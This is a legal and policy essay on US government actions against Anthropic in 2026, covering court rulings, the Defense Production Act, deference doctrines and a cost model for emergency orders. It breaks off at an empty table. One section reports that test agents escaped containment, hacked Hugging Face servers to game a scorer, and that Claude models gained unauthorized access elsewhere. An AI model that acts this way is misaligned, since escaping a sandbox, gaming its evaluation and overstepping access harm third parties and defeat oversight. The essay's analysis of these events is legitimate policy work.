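On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress had explained the threats it meant to address. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by November 20.

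### Why the two courts disagreed

| Issue | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Actions under review | The President's order, Hegseth's order and the section 3252 designation | The section 4713 exclusion |
| Meaning of supply chain risk | Covert hostile acts by an adversary | Control over how a product works, whatever the motive |
| Why the department acted | To punish public criticism | Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
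| Notice | Required beforehand, since nothing was urgent | Prompt notice and a later chance to respond were enough |
| Evidence of risk | Nothing specific to Anthropic | Claude's refusals and the dispute over an operation |

Much of the courts' disagreement over the definition comes from differences in the statutes' wording. "Any person" is broader than "an adversary", and "manipulate" applies more easily than "subvert" to a company that acts openly. Section 4713 also expressly allows late notice in urgent cases. A judge could therefore agree with both courts' readings of the statutes.

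The constitutional rulings are harder to reconcile, since the First Amendment applies the same way whichever statute an official cites. Lin had more evidence of retaliation directly at issue, because Anthropic was challenging the two social media orders in her court. The formal standards of review are similar, so they explain little of the difference. In practice, the D.C. Circuit deferred more to the department on national security, while Lin checked the department's explanation against the timing and the emails.

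The courts also gave different weight to Claude's refusals. Lin discussed a 2025 incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and nothing in the record suggested that the agency suspected malice. If the D.C. Circuit was counting the same incident, that incident is weak evidence about the models built for military use. The disagreement over the overseas operation is better evidence, although Amodei had told the department before the designation that Anthropic did not object to the use in question.

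Both judgments can stand at once. Lin's order lets civilian agencies buy from Anthropic and protects its unrelated business with defence contractors, but the section 4713 exclusion still keeps Claude out of the Defense Department's supply chain. Anthropic never got temporary relief under section 4713, and even an expedited case lasted more than six months.

### The Defense Production Act

Under Title I of the Defense Production Act, the government can compel a company to accept a contract that the President considers necessary for national defence. Officials call such a contract a rated order. The Defense Department places rated orders routinely, mostly for ordinary military supplies, under regulations that BIS administers.

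A rated order binds one company and needs no public comment. The company has a short period to accept it or give a permitted reason for refusing. Wilfully disobeying the order can bring a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison, and the government can ask a court to order compliance. The Act also protects the company from liability to other customers if complying delays their orders.

Regulations under the Act follow their own procedure, which requires the agency to publish a proposal, take comments for at least 30 days and answer them in the final rule. BIS used this procedure for its 2024 proposal on reports by AI developers. An official can skip advance comments by finding that "urgent and compelling circumstances" make them impracticable. In that case the regulation can only be temporary, the official must publish the finding with brief reasons, and the public must get 30 days to comment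 before any final version.

This is a useful model for fast rules because it allows immediate action but doesn't let a rule become permanent without public comment. The Act also allows more judicial review than export control law does, because it exempts its regulations from the APA's rulemaking sections but not from the APA's chapter on judicial review. A developer could therefore ask a court to set aside an agency's order as arbitrary or beyond the agency's statutory authority.

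The power to issue rated orders was still in force in early December 2026. If Congress let it expire on December 11, the special rulemaking procedure would lapse with it. A separate 1948 law lets the President place compulsory orders for some military supplies, but Congress wrote it with factories in mind, and it is doubtful that the law covers an AI model.

### Whether the Act could force a change to a model

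The Act clearly supports an order to deliver something a company already sells. If the department wanted more of Claude's existing service than Anthropic had capacity for, it could probably get priority over commercial customers. Priority would not have settled the February dispute, which was about the conditions of use.

An order to supply the same model without the two restrictions would be more open to dispute. For the military version of Claude, these limits existed only in the contract and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them, so it could have complied without changing any code. However, the priority regulations let a company refuse a rated order if the buyer will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale". Anthropic could argue that the limits were such terms because they had applied to the department from the start. The government could answer that the exception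 covers matters such as price and payment, and does not let a supplier decide which military operations to support.

The hardest case would be an order to retrain Claude to stop refusing certain requests. The same regulations let a company turn down an order for an item it does not supply, and a model with different behaviour is arguably a different item. Changing a trained model is harder than deleting a clause from a contract, because developers would have to train and test a new version, which might behave worse in other ways.

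The government's best argument for compelling a company to make a new product is that the Defense Production Act extends to anyone "capable" of performing a contract. In March 2020 President Trump invoked the Act to have General Motors make ventilators, which the company had not previously sold. But General Motors was already preparing to make them with a medical manufacturer, so no court had to decide how far the Act lets the government force an unwilling company to make a new product. The Bureau of Industry and Security could also suspend the exceptions in its regulations through a temporary rule, without first taking comments.

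Even then, a developer could argue under the First Amendment that its choices about what a model will say or refuse to say are expression, and that the government may not force it to make different ones. Courts have not settled whether training a model counts as expression. The argument would be stronger for a model's political or moral values than for a technical feature such as speed.

The Act also excludes contracts of employment, which limits what it can do in practice. Officials could order Anthropic to retrain Claude, but they could not use a rated order to stop its researchers from resigning. If a court later struck down the order, the government might already have the new model, and the company would have no easy way to make sure that every copy was deleted.

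## What courts can still review

The two courts that examined the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic differed partly in how far they trusted the department's judgement. Lawyers call this deference, a term that covers three questions: whether a judge must accept the government's reading of a statute, whether a judge must accept its view of the facts and future dangers, and whether a judge may hear the case at all.

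In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that courts no longer have to defer to agencies on what unclear statutes mean. It has left deference to the government on security risks largely intact, and Congress can still keep many disputes out of court. A developer with the better reading of a statute may therefore be unable to use it to overturn an agency's decision.

### Chevron and Loper Bright

For 40 years, courts followed *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984) when they reviewed an agency's reading of a statute. The Clean Air Act required permits for certain new or altered "stationary sources" of pollution, and the Environmental Protection Agency let states treat an entire plant as one source. The Supreme Court upheld that reading and set out a two-step test. If Congress had directly answered the question, a judge applied that answer. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the judge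 had to accept any "permissible" agency reading, even if the judge would have read the words differently.

The U.S. Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Chief Justice John Roberts relied on section 706 of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which requires courts to "decide all relevant questions of law". Section 706 sets deferential standards for reviewing an agency's policy choices and findings of fact but none for reviewing its legal interpretations, so Roberts concluded that Congress had left legal interpretation to judges.

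Judges can still give weight to an agency's reading of a statute, especially if the agency adopted it when the statute was new and has kept to it since. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would have a weak claim to that weight if it defended the June 2026 order against Anthropic, because its advisory opinions from 2009 to 2014 generally treated remote use of software as outside its controls.

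Congress can also give an agency discretion, either by letting it define a term or by using flexible words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". A judge then decides how far the discretion extends and whether the agency reasoned sensibly within it. Security statutes often use such language, so Loper Bright may change less in this field than in others.

Justice Elena Kagan, who dissented, used AI as an example at oral argument. She said Congress could hardly see a week ahead on AI, and she thought it would want experts to fill the gaps in its laws. The majority answered that judges can learn from an agency's expertise without being bound by its legal conclusions.

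### Loper Bright without the APA

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024), the Court held that Chevron violated section 706. The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) exempts most export controls from that section. The government could therefore argue that Loper Bright does not apply to an export order.

A challenger has a good reply, because Roberts described section 706 as writing down a tradition that goes back to *Marbury v. Madison* (1803), and that tradition does not disappear when Congress exempts a statute from the APA. Chevron also assumed that Congress wants agencies to settle ambiguities, which the Court called a fiction. That assumption is no more realistic for export controls than for fishing. Justice Clarence Thomas went further and wrote that Chevron violated the Constitution's separation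 of powers. If he is right, Congress could not bring Chevron back by exempting a statute from the APA, but the majority did not adopt his argument.

The challenger would probably win this point but gain little from it, because ECRA removes both section 706 and the APA's general right to sue over unlawful agency action. For an ordinary claim that an agency misread ECRA, a company is left with ultra vires review, which requires a much clearer violation. A judge could read an unclear provision independently, conclude that BIS had probably got it wrong, and still have to dismiss the case.

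The federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) took this approach in *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022). The Commerce Department had restricted exports to a textile company over alleged forced labour in Xinjiang, western China. The company argued that ECRA did not allow such restrictions on human rights grounds. The court accepted that it could conduct ultra vires review despite the exemption, but found that the company was unlikely to show that the department had breached any clear and mandatory limit. The court ruled before *Loper Bright* was decided, but the result did not depend on *Chevron*.

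Loper Bright could help a company more if the government prosecuted it for ignoring an export order, though few executives would risk prison to get a ruling this way. The company could argue in its defence that ECRA did not authorize the order, and the judge would have to interpret the statute to decide whether there had been a crime.

### Van Loon and other rulings since 2024

The APA does apply to sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), where Loper Bright has already mattered. In August 2022 the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that mixes cryptocurrency from many users so that outsiders cannot easily trace it. North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money. Six users sued, including one who had used it to donate anonymously to Ukraine's war effort.

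The dispute in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024) was about the word "property" in IEEPA. The trial judge deferred to OFAC's definition and ruled for the government, but the Fifth Circuit reversed, holding that property must be capable of being owned. Tornado Cash's core programs ran automatically on a public network. In 2020 the developers permanently gave up their power to change or remove at least 20 of them, in a procedure with more than 1,100 participants. After that, nobody could control these programs or exclude anyone from using them.

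OFAC pointed to its regulations, which define property to include "contracts of any nature whatsoever" and services. The judges answered that even under those regulations, property had to be something a person could own, so they did not decide whether OFAC's definitions deserve special weight because IEEPA expressly allows regulations "prescribing definitions". That question matters to AI developers because, if Treasury can define IEEPA's terms, it could write a definition that clearly covers remote access to a model, and a court might accept it even after Loper Bright.

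Sidley's *Global Arbitration, Trade and Advocacy Update* (2024), a law firm's analysis, notes that the ruling binds only the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, and concerns only programs that nobody can alter. But the firm thinks the reasoning weakens other sanctions on autonomous technology. Downloaded copies of an open-weight model are partly comparable because the developer cannot recall them, but someone may still own the copyright or the computer holding a copy. The ruling would not help a company like Anthropic, which controls the servers that run its models.

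Although the judges owed Treasury no deference on the law, the users waited more than 27 months from the first sanctions for the appeals court to correct the agency's mistake. Treasury did not lift the sanctions until March 2025.

The government can still win when courts interpret the law for themselves, though there are too few cases to show whether it usually does. The D.C. Circuit interpreted section 4713 for itself and ruled for the Defense Department against Anthropic. In September 2025 a trial judge in Washington upheld the department's listing of DJI, a Chinese drone maker, as a Chinese military company. The judge rejected part of the department's legal argument and several of its grounds for the listing, but found enough evidence that DJI contributed to China's defence industry.

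### Deference on security risks

Thomas Egan lost his job as a labourer at a base that repaired nuclear-armed submarines after the Navy refused him a security clearance. The Navy based its refusal on his criminal convictions, his failure to disclose some of them, and his past drinking problems. A federal employment board normally reviewed dismissals, but in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the board could not second-guess the refusal of the clearance. Deciding whether someone might reveal secrets requires a prediction, and the Court did not think outsiders could judge how much risk was acceptable.

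Egan concerned access to classified information, although government lawyers often cite it for a broader presidential power over national security. The Court wrote that judges are reluctant to intrude on security matters "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise". Egan himself received written reasons and answered them before the Navy decided, whereas Anthropic had no formal chance to respond before the June order. The case therefore supports deferring to a security judgement much more strongly than it supports making one without a hearing.

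In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court deferred to the government even in a case about speech. Congress had made it a crime to give "material support", including training and expert advice, to foreign groups that the State Department designated as terrorist organizations. American activists wanted to teach two such groups to settle disputes peacefully through international law. The Court held 6 to 3 that Congress could forbid this, because even peaceful help might free up a group's resources for violence or make it look more legitimate.

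Roberts explained why he himself found this persuasive, then gave weight to findings by Congress and a State Department official's sworn statement. Justia's summary of *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) emphasizes that the two branches agreed. Pildes (2010), in *Today's Court Decision on The Material Support Statute*, also read the case as deference to Congress and the executive acting together. On that reading, the case would give the Commerce Department limited help in defending the June order, because Congress had made no finding about the danger of Anthropic's models. The Court also refused to defer to the government's view of what the First Amendment means.

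In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Court deferred to the President acting under a broad statute. President Trump had restricted entry by citizens of several countries, most of which had Muslim majorities. Immigration law lets the President suspend the entry of foreigners whenever he finds that their entry "would be detrimental to the interests of the United States". The Court assumed that it could review whether he had followed that law, and ruled 5 to 4 that he had.

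The challengers also argued that the restrictions were religious discrimination, citing Trump's campaign call to bar Muslims from the country. The majority considered his statements but asked only whether the policy could reasonably rest on a legitimate security purpose. Under that approach, a developer that proved a bad motive might still fail to defeat an order. However, courts give Presidents unusual freedom over the admission of foreigners. When Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California, she treated officials' statements as strong evidence of unlawful retaliation against an American company.

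### TikTok v. Garland

In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), TikTok, its Chinese owner ByteDance and groups of users argued before the U.S. Supreme Court that a federal law violated the First Amendment. The law, which Congress passed in April 2024, made it illegal to distribute or maintain TikTok in the United States unless ByteDance sold it within 270 days, by January 19, 2025. The app had 170 million American users, and the case involved secret evidence.

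TikTok and ByteDance sued in May 2024. The D.C. Circuit rejected all the constitutional challenges that December, according to the Congressional Research Service's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland*. The Supreme Court then moved very quickly:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 16, 2024 | TikTok and its users ask the Court to suspend the law |
| December 18 | The Court agrees to decide the case |
| January 3, 2025 | The two sides finish their written arguments |
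| January 10 | The Court hears the case |
| January 17 | The Court upholds the law, two days before the deadline |

The justices ruled unanimously, in an unsigned opinion. They assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied, though Justice Sonia Sotomayor thought it clearly did. Courts are most suspicious of laws that target what people say, but the government's main reason for this law was to stop China from collecting Americans' personal data, which has nothing to do with the content of videos. The Court therefore applied a less strict test, asking whether the law served an important interest without restricting substantially more speech than necessary.

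TikTok argued that China was unlikely to demand users' data because it had better ways to get intelligence. The Court said that judges owe "substantial deference" to Congress's predictions, and found it reasonable to infer that China might make such a demand even if it never had. It also said that Congress did not have to choose a milder solution, such as limits on data sharing, just because one might have worked.

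The government's other reason, that China could secretly alter what Americans saw on the app, came much closer to regulating speech. The Court avoided deciding whether that reason was lawful by concluding that Congress would have passed the law over data collection alone.

Government lawyers had filed classified evidence that TikTok and its lawyers could not see. The Court said in a footnote that it had relied only on the public record. Justice Neil Gorsuch welcomed this in a separate opinion, because people normally have a right to see the evidence against them and rebut it. He suggested that Congress or the committee that writes court rules might look for a fair way to handle such evidence. The footnote did not forbid secret evidence, and lower courts still accept it in some sanctions cases. But the government won a major security case on the public record alone, which makes it harder to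 argue that a court can never test an AI order on public evidence.

In the ABA Journal, constitutional law scholar Erwin Chemerinsky criticized the Court for failing to test how serious the threat was. Speed may have contributed. Justice Gorsuch noted that the justices had only two weeks to decide the case, and he called his own views tentative. The Court also stressed that its ruling was narrow.

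After the ruling, TikTok went dark and then quickly came back, according to Wiggin and Dana's *Supreme Court Update* (2025). Although the judges had been under pressure to rule quickly, President Trump postponed enforcement, and ByteDance kept control of the American business for another year.

The Supreme Court ruled 32 days after TikTok's request, which shows that courts can decide a large security case quickly. But even that pace would have been too slow to review the June 2026 order against Anthropic while it was in force, because the order lasted only 18 days. The Court also had a finished lower-court record, and the whole dispute took more than eight months from the first lawsuit. TikTok could keep operating during those months because Congress had delayed the ban, whereas Anthropic had to comply at once.

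The government would also have less to rely on in a case about an American AI model. The justices deferred to a law that the House passed 352 to 65 and the Senate passed 79 to 18, after years of public concern about a company under foreign control, while a letter signed by one Cabinet member has no such support.

### Constitutional claims

Even where Congress has ruled out review under the APA, courts can usually still hear constitutional claims. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Webster, Director of Central Intelligence v. Doe* (1988). The CIA dismissed an electronics technician after he told a security officer that he was gay. The law let the Director dismiss an employee whenever he "shall deem such termination necessary or advisable". The Court held that judges could not review the decision under the APA because those words gave them no standard to apply.

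The technician could still claim that the CIA had violated his constitutional rights. The Court would not read a statute as barring such claims unless Congress had clearly said so, and Congress had not. Justice Antonin Scalia dissented, arguing that a decision cannot sensibly be both unreviewable and open to constitutional review. The majority's approach has lasted, and the D.C. Circuit reasoned similarly in the Ralls case on foreign investment. Since ECRA does not mention constitutional claims, a developer could very probably bring one against an export order.

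A developer might argue that officials had denied it a fair hearing, that they had punished it for its speech, or that the model itself is a form of speech. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) compares this last argument to the case of Daniel Bernstein, who in the 1990s challenged the requirement to get an export licence before publishing encryption code. A trial judge and an appeals panel both agreed that source code was speech. The appeals court later withdrew the panel's opinion, and the government relaxed its rules, so the case left no binding precedent.

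Mark and Scher expect courts to protect the algorithms behind a model and the text people use it to write, but not its weights. If they are right about the text, the lack of procedure in an export letter is also a constitutional problem. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court held that officials who require permission for speech must decide quickly and allow a prompt ruling by a judge. Section 744.22 of the export regulations, which Commerce used against Anthropic, provides for neither. The government would answer that it was regulating a dangerous tool and that any effect on speech was incidental.

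### Ultra vires review

A company without a constitutional claim or access to the APA can ask for ultra vires review. The model is *Leedom v. Kyne* (1958), in which a labour board had put professional and non-professional workers in the same bargaining unit. The statute expressly forbade this unless most of the professionals voted for it, and the board had not let them vote. The Supreme Court allowed the lawsuit even though no statute provided for one.

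Claims that an agency acted ultra vires, or beyond its legal powers, rarely succeed, as the U.S. Supreme Court showed in *NRC v. Texas* (2025). Texas and a landowning company, Fasken, opposed a federal licence for storing nuclear waste in the state. Ordinarily, only formal parties to the licensing case could challenge the licence in court, and neither had become one. They argued instead that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had acted ultra vires. The Court refused, 6 to 3, to hear their challenge.

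The majority wrote that a challenger must show that an agency acted beyond its powers and "contrary to a specific prohibition" in a statute. Showing that the agency probably misread the law is not enough. Ultra vires review is also unavailable if the challenger has another adequate route to court or if Congress has barred all review. The Court compared such a claim to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football that seldom succeeds. *Supreme Court narrows path to challenge NRC decisions* (Farah, 2025) reported that at least two legal experts expected the ruling to limit challenges to other executive actions too.

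This standard changes which arguments against the June order are strongest. Legion, the legal software company that sued over the order, had a good argument that using a model over the internet is not an export. But that is an ordinary dispute about the limits of an agency's authority, and the Court said challengers often dress up such disputes as ultra vires claims.

Section 4817 of ECRA, which protects informational materials and requires a comment period, comes closer to a specific prohibition. But even if Commerce clearly breached it, a court might uphold the order because Commerce also relied on section 744.22.

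### The major questions doctrine

The major questions doctrine requires clear authorization from Congress for an extraordinary power. Judges decide whether a power is extraordinary by looking at how much it would affect the economy or a political dispute, whether the agency has used it before, and whether it fits the agency's normal work. The Supreme Court used the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) to reject a plan for shifting electricity generation away from coal, and Roberts invoked it in the 2026 tariff case, *Learning Resources v. Trump*.

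The justices disagree about whether the major questions doctrine applies to national security, and neither view has a majority. In a separate opinion in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the Court had never used the doctrine in national security or foreign policy cases. He reasoned that Congress usually means to give Presidents broad authority in those areas. In *Learning Resources*, Roberts refused to exempt foreign affairs from the doctrine, but only two other justices joined that part of his opinion.

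Kavanaugh's argument fits sudden foreign threats well, since Congress cannot foresee them all, but it fits less well when officials use a foreign-affairs statute to regulate a domestic industry. Mark and Scher think the doctrine would require new legislation before an agency could make developers get approval for their models. That seems right for a general licensing system. A temporary order about two models is a harder case, because Congress wrote ECRA to control technology and a single order affects far less of the economy than general licensing would.

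The doctrine also works poorly without the APA. It ordinarily requires the government to show that a statute clearly permits its action, but in ultra vires review the challenger must show that a statute clearly prohibits it. A developer could therefore lose even after persuading a judge that Congress never clearly authorized the control of AI models by letter.

### Where the decided cases fall

The grid sorts cases by the ground of challenge and by whether the APA, or a statute with similar review, applied. The right-hand column includes challenges to Presidents and to Acts of Congress, since the APA covers neither. Anthropic's two cases appear under the statutes at issue, section 3252 in California and section 4713 in the D.C. Circuit. Hesai is a Chinese company, and Judge Lin relied on the due process ruling in its case.

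| Ground of challenge | APA or similar review applies | No such review |
|---|---|---|
| Officials misread the statute | The judge decides independently. Government lost Van Loon and section 3252; won section 4713 | Usually ultra vires review only. Government won Changji Esquel, NRC v. Texas and Trump v. Hawaii |
| Officials misjudged the facts or the risk | The judge checks the evidence, with deference. Government won DJI and section 4713; lost section 3252 | Usually no review. Government won Egan and the statutory claim in Webster |
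| Congress did not clearly grant a major power | Government lost Learning Resources, but only three justices relied on the doctrine | No security case decided on this ground |
| Officials or Congress violated the Constitution | Government lost section 3252 and Hesai; won section 4713 | Claims usually survive. Government lost Ralls and, at trial, Bernstein; won Humanitarian Law Project, Trump v. Hawaii and TikTok; Webster's claim could proceed |

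The June export order belongs in the right-hand column, where challengers have done best by arguing that the procedure was unfair. If Anthropic had sued and won on that ground, a judge might have ordered the Commerce Department to disclose its unclassified evidence and consider Anthropic's reply, as a court did for Ralls. The department could then have issued the same order again with better reasons.

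## When speed is worth the loss of review

Courts can do little about many fast security orders, and some legal scholars think this is right or at least unavoidable. Eric Posner of the University of Chicago and Adrian Vermeule of Harvard made the best-known case for this view in *The Executive Unbound* (2010). They argued that the President and the agencies govern with little restraint from Congress or the courts, especially in a crisis, and that public opinion keeps them from becoming tyrants.

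Much of the book describes how government works rather than how it should work. Posner later complained, in *The Executive Unbound, Trump ed*, that many readers thought the book claimed that the President's power has no limits. The advice is clearer in an essay by Posner (2013), *Deference to the Executive in the United States After September 11*, which defends a "deference thesis" that legislatures and courts should defer to the executive during a security emergency. The argument's premises are that harm can come quickly and be irreversible, officials know things they cannot reveal, judges lack expertise, and politics discourages abuse.

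### How quickly harm can happen

The Austrian, a libertarian magazine, quotes a passage in which Posner and Vermeule define an emergency as a time when conditions change "with maximum speed" and the government must respond at once. They take the idea that legislatures and courts "come too late" from Carl Schmitt, a German legal theorist who later joined the Nazi Party.

Posner and Vermeule argue in *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State* that Congress seldom prepares for crises because its members gain little by legislating for one that has not happened. When a crisis comes, officials stretch old laws. In 1933 President Roosevelt regulated banks under a 1917 law on trading with the enemy, and in 2008 the government rescued the insurer AIG under a 1932 law on lending. The Commerce Department's use of export law against two AI models in June 2026 fits this pattern.

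The best evidence so far for the premise came a month after that order, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack with some safeguards turned off. In the test, ExploitGym, a model must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code. Many copies of the models worked on it as separate agents, without internet access. They found a way to leave each other messages in an internal store of software packages, and to reach the internet through it.

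OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that on July 10 an agent found exposed passwords for Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The next day agents were running commands on the platform's servers, and by July 12 they had administrator-level access to several groups of servers. An investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and 700 joined the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it.

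Those two days left no time for a comment period or court hearing, but a faster order would not have helped, because nobody who could have stopped the agents knew what they were doing. Hugging Face announced a break-in on July 16. OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. OpenAI's security alert came on July 19, and the company publicly accepted responsibility on July 21.

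In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents using the message board and the internet, but the managers who handled a related outage in early July did not know how serious this was. A duty to monitor such tests and report escapes would probably have gained more time than any emergency power, and an agency with the necessary authority could impose that duty through ordinary rulemaking.

An export order would also have been a poor fit, because the main model was for internal research and the attack did not require a foreign user. On July 23 the White House was "monitoring" the incident (Revell, 2026, *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face*). No export order against OpenAI is publicly known.

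*AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026) reports that Anthropic checked its own tests after the incident and found three similar cases since April, in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside companies. The premise that speed is worth the loss of review is most persuasive when a dangerous model is already on sale and its developer will not act. David Sacks, the presidential adviser, said this had happened in June.

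A mistaken order can do lasting damage too. The day after the June order, the Chinese company Z.ai released a new open-weight model, advertised as available across borders. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) treat the release as a response to the shutdown. But Z.ai cannot have built a model overnight, so the order probably changed its advertising more than its product. They argue more convincingly that foreign customers who have seen a service disappear in an evening may not want to depend on it again.

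### Secret information

Posner argues that emergency policy depends on information that must stay secret, while Congress and the courts are open by nature and tradition. The Hugging Face attack shows why some secrecy is reasonable. The agents used software flaws that nobody had reported, and publishing the details before engineers had fixed them would have helped other attackers. But the need for secrecy was temporary, and OpenAI published a technical report about six weeks after the attack.

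The most relevant reply is Ashley Deeks's *The Double Black Box* (2025). Deeks, a law professor, describes national security decisions as a black box because officials classify so much that outsiders struggle to oversee them. AI adds a second box, since even the officials using a system may not understand how it reached its answer. A Just Security essay, also titled *The Double Black Box*, stresses that the worry does not depend on bad intentions, because honest people who work in secret can become careless or talk each other into a mistake.

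Deeks writes about the government's own use of AI, as a review by Patel (2025) makes clear, but the argument extends fairly easily to the government's regulation of AI. An official who restricts a model relies on tests of a system that nobody fully understands, and may then classify the results. If the tests were flawed, classification prevents the developer from pointing out the flaw and the public from learning of it.

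Posner also assumes that officials know more than everyone else. In June their main information apparently came from Amazon. Its chief executive took its researchers' findings about the jailbreak to the Treasury Secretary, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). In July the important records belonged to OpenAI and Hugging Face. Officials may also have had intelligence about foreign users of Anthropic's models, which would be a good reason to keep part of the evidence secret but would not explain why they gave Anthropic nothing in writing about the jailbreak.

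According to Carnegie Mellon University's account of a March 2026 event, Deeks said that the United States and its allies "are going to need speed" against cyberattacks. She also warned that automated tools could turn a clash into a full conflict almost by accident.

### Expertise

Posner argues that the executive has a clear chain of command and people trained to counter threats, while judges have neither. Stephen Holmes, a critic of the deference thesis, answered with a story about his daughter, who needed a blood transfusion in an emergency room. Two nurses read her blood type aloud from the bag and from her chart, then swapped and did it again. Every second mattered, but hospitals have learned that the check prevents more deaths than the delay causes. Holmes concluded that people under pressure need rules more than freedom.

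Posner replied that rules work for recurring situations, because experience shows which rule is best. He argued that a new kind of emergency needs judgement, and that even doctors abandon a protocol when it plainly does not fit the patient.

Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute showed that jailbreaks recur. According to Rasser, CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, had carried out more than 40 evaluations by July 2026. By Posner's own reasoning, officials should respond to a reported jailbreak with a protocol in which they reproduce it, try the same request on other models, and ask the developer for an explanation. An attack on a company by hundreds of agents working together was much newer, so officials would have had a better excuse to improvise.

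The government also has less expertise than the premise suggests. Rasser puts CAISI's staff at about 30 and its total funding since 2024 at about $30 million. The National Security Agency knows far more about hacking, but the June order did not go through interagency review.

Judges can ask whether a model was tested even if they don't test it themselves. Judge Lin did not need to know how Claude works to see that the Pentagon had no record of considering milder measures. Posner has moved slightly toward this view and now thinks courts should have a limited role in reviewing regulators' cost-benefit analysis. But he made that point about ordinary regulation and did not withdraw his view of emergencies.

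### Political restraint

Vermeule says the modern President has sweeping legal powers but is "enslaved to the opinion polls" (Vermeule 2011, in *The Constitution in 2020*). He told Stern (2011) that Presidents want to win the next election and leave a good reputation. Posner adds that officials can hide how they make counterterrorism policy but not a terrorist attack.

Fear of blame mostly pushes officials toward issuing too many orders. Voters will blame them for an attack that banning a model could have prevented, but rarely find out when a banned model was harmless. Secrecy makes unnecessary orders harder to spot.

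Public opinion also offers little protection to an unpopular target. The American Conservative objects that Presidents in emergencies may lie, retaliate or look for scapegoats, citing the internment of Japanese Americans during the Second World War. The harm to an AI company would be far less serious, but a President could likewise punish a company that his supporters dislike without losing much support.

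*Binding the Executive (by Law or by Politics)* (Huq, 2012) argues that political checks alone cannot restrain Presidents, and that law and politics restrain them together. During the 2008 financial crisis, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson went down on one knee to ask House Speaker Nancy Pelosi for help with the bank rescue, because the law did not let him spend the money without Congress. *Law Matters, Even to the Executive* (Mortenson, 2014) similarly argues that legal rules often stop Presidents from following the security policy they want.

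Posner and Vermeule can fairly reply that Congress gave the administration most of what it asked for in 2008, and that the Supreme Court's rulings for Guantánamo Bay detainees after September 11 gave them more procedure but did not order anyone's release. The 2026 tariff ruling gives each side some support, because it stopped the President but only after importers had been paying the tariffs for about a year.

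### A simple cost model

A short calculation can show when it is better to act first. It is only an illustration, and the dollar figures are hypothetical.

Suppose officials suspect that a model is dangerous. Let p be the chance that they are right, H the harm per day that an order would prevent, and D the number of days they would spend on procedure before acting. The expected harm from waiting is p × H × D.

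If national security authorities act at once, they may restrict a safe model. Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous, C the daily cost of a mistaken order, and T the number of days until someone corrects it. The expected cost of a mistaken order is then (1 − p) × C × T.

In this example, there is a 10% chance that the danger is real, the preventable harm is $50 million a day, and a mistaken order costs $10 million a day. The 30-day wait matches the comment period BIS used in 2024, and the 18 days match the length of the June order.

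| Course of action | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Wait 30 days before acting | 10% × $50 million × 30 | $150 million |
| Act now, correct a mistake after 18 days | 90% × $10 million × 18 | $162 million |
| Act now, correct a mistake after 5 days | 90% × $10 million × 5 | $45 million |
| Check for 3 days before acting | 10% × $50 million × 3 | $15 million |

With these figures, an immediate order beats a 30-day wait only if someone can correct a mistake within about 17 days. Reviewing the order after it takes effect makes this possible, because it shortens T and leaves D at zero.

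A three-day check beforehand is better still, if it gives a reliable answer. But if the preventable harm were $500 million a day, the three-day delay would cost $150 million, and acting at once with a review within five days would be cheaper.

Later review can also go wrong. A hearing might reveal the jailbreak to people who would use it, though a judge can reduce that risk by closing the courtroom. A judge might also suspend a correct order. If judges suspended one correct order in five, for ten days each time, the expected cost in the example would rise by $10 million (10% × 20% × $50 million × 10). The total expected cost of acting now and reviewing within five days would then be $55 million, still far less than the cost of waiting 30 days.

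Fast review helps less if most of the damage comes on the first day, for instance because customers leave at once and don't return. The formula also spreads harm evenly over time. If a disaster could happen in a single day, the daily average is misleading and the case for acting before review is much stronger.

H includes only the harm that the order would prevent. If attackers could get the same help from other models in June, as Anthropic's tests suggested, H was close to zero, and an order would not have been worth issuing, however quickly officials corrected it. The formula also works only if the estimates are honest. An official who wants to punish a company can claim that p is high, so someone else has to check the estimate.

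### How long real orders lasted

The table puts real cases beside the model. Days run from the announcement or signing unless the table gives another starting point.

| Measure | Time to effect | Interim relief from a court | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
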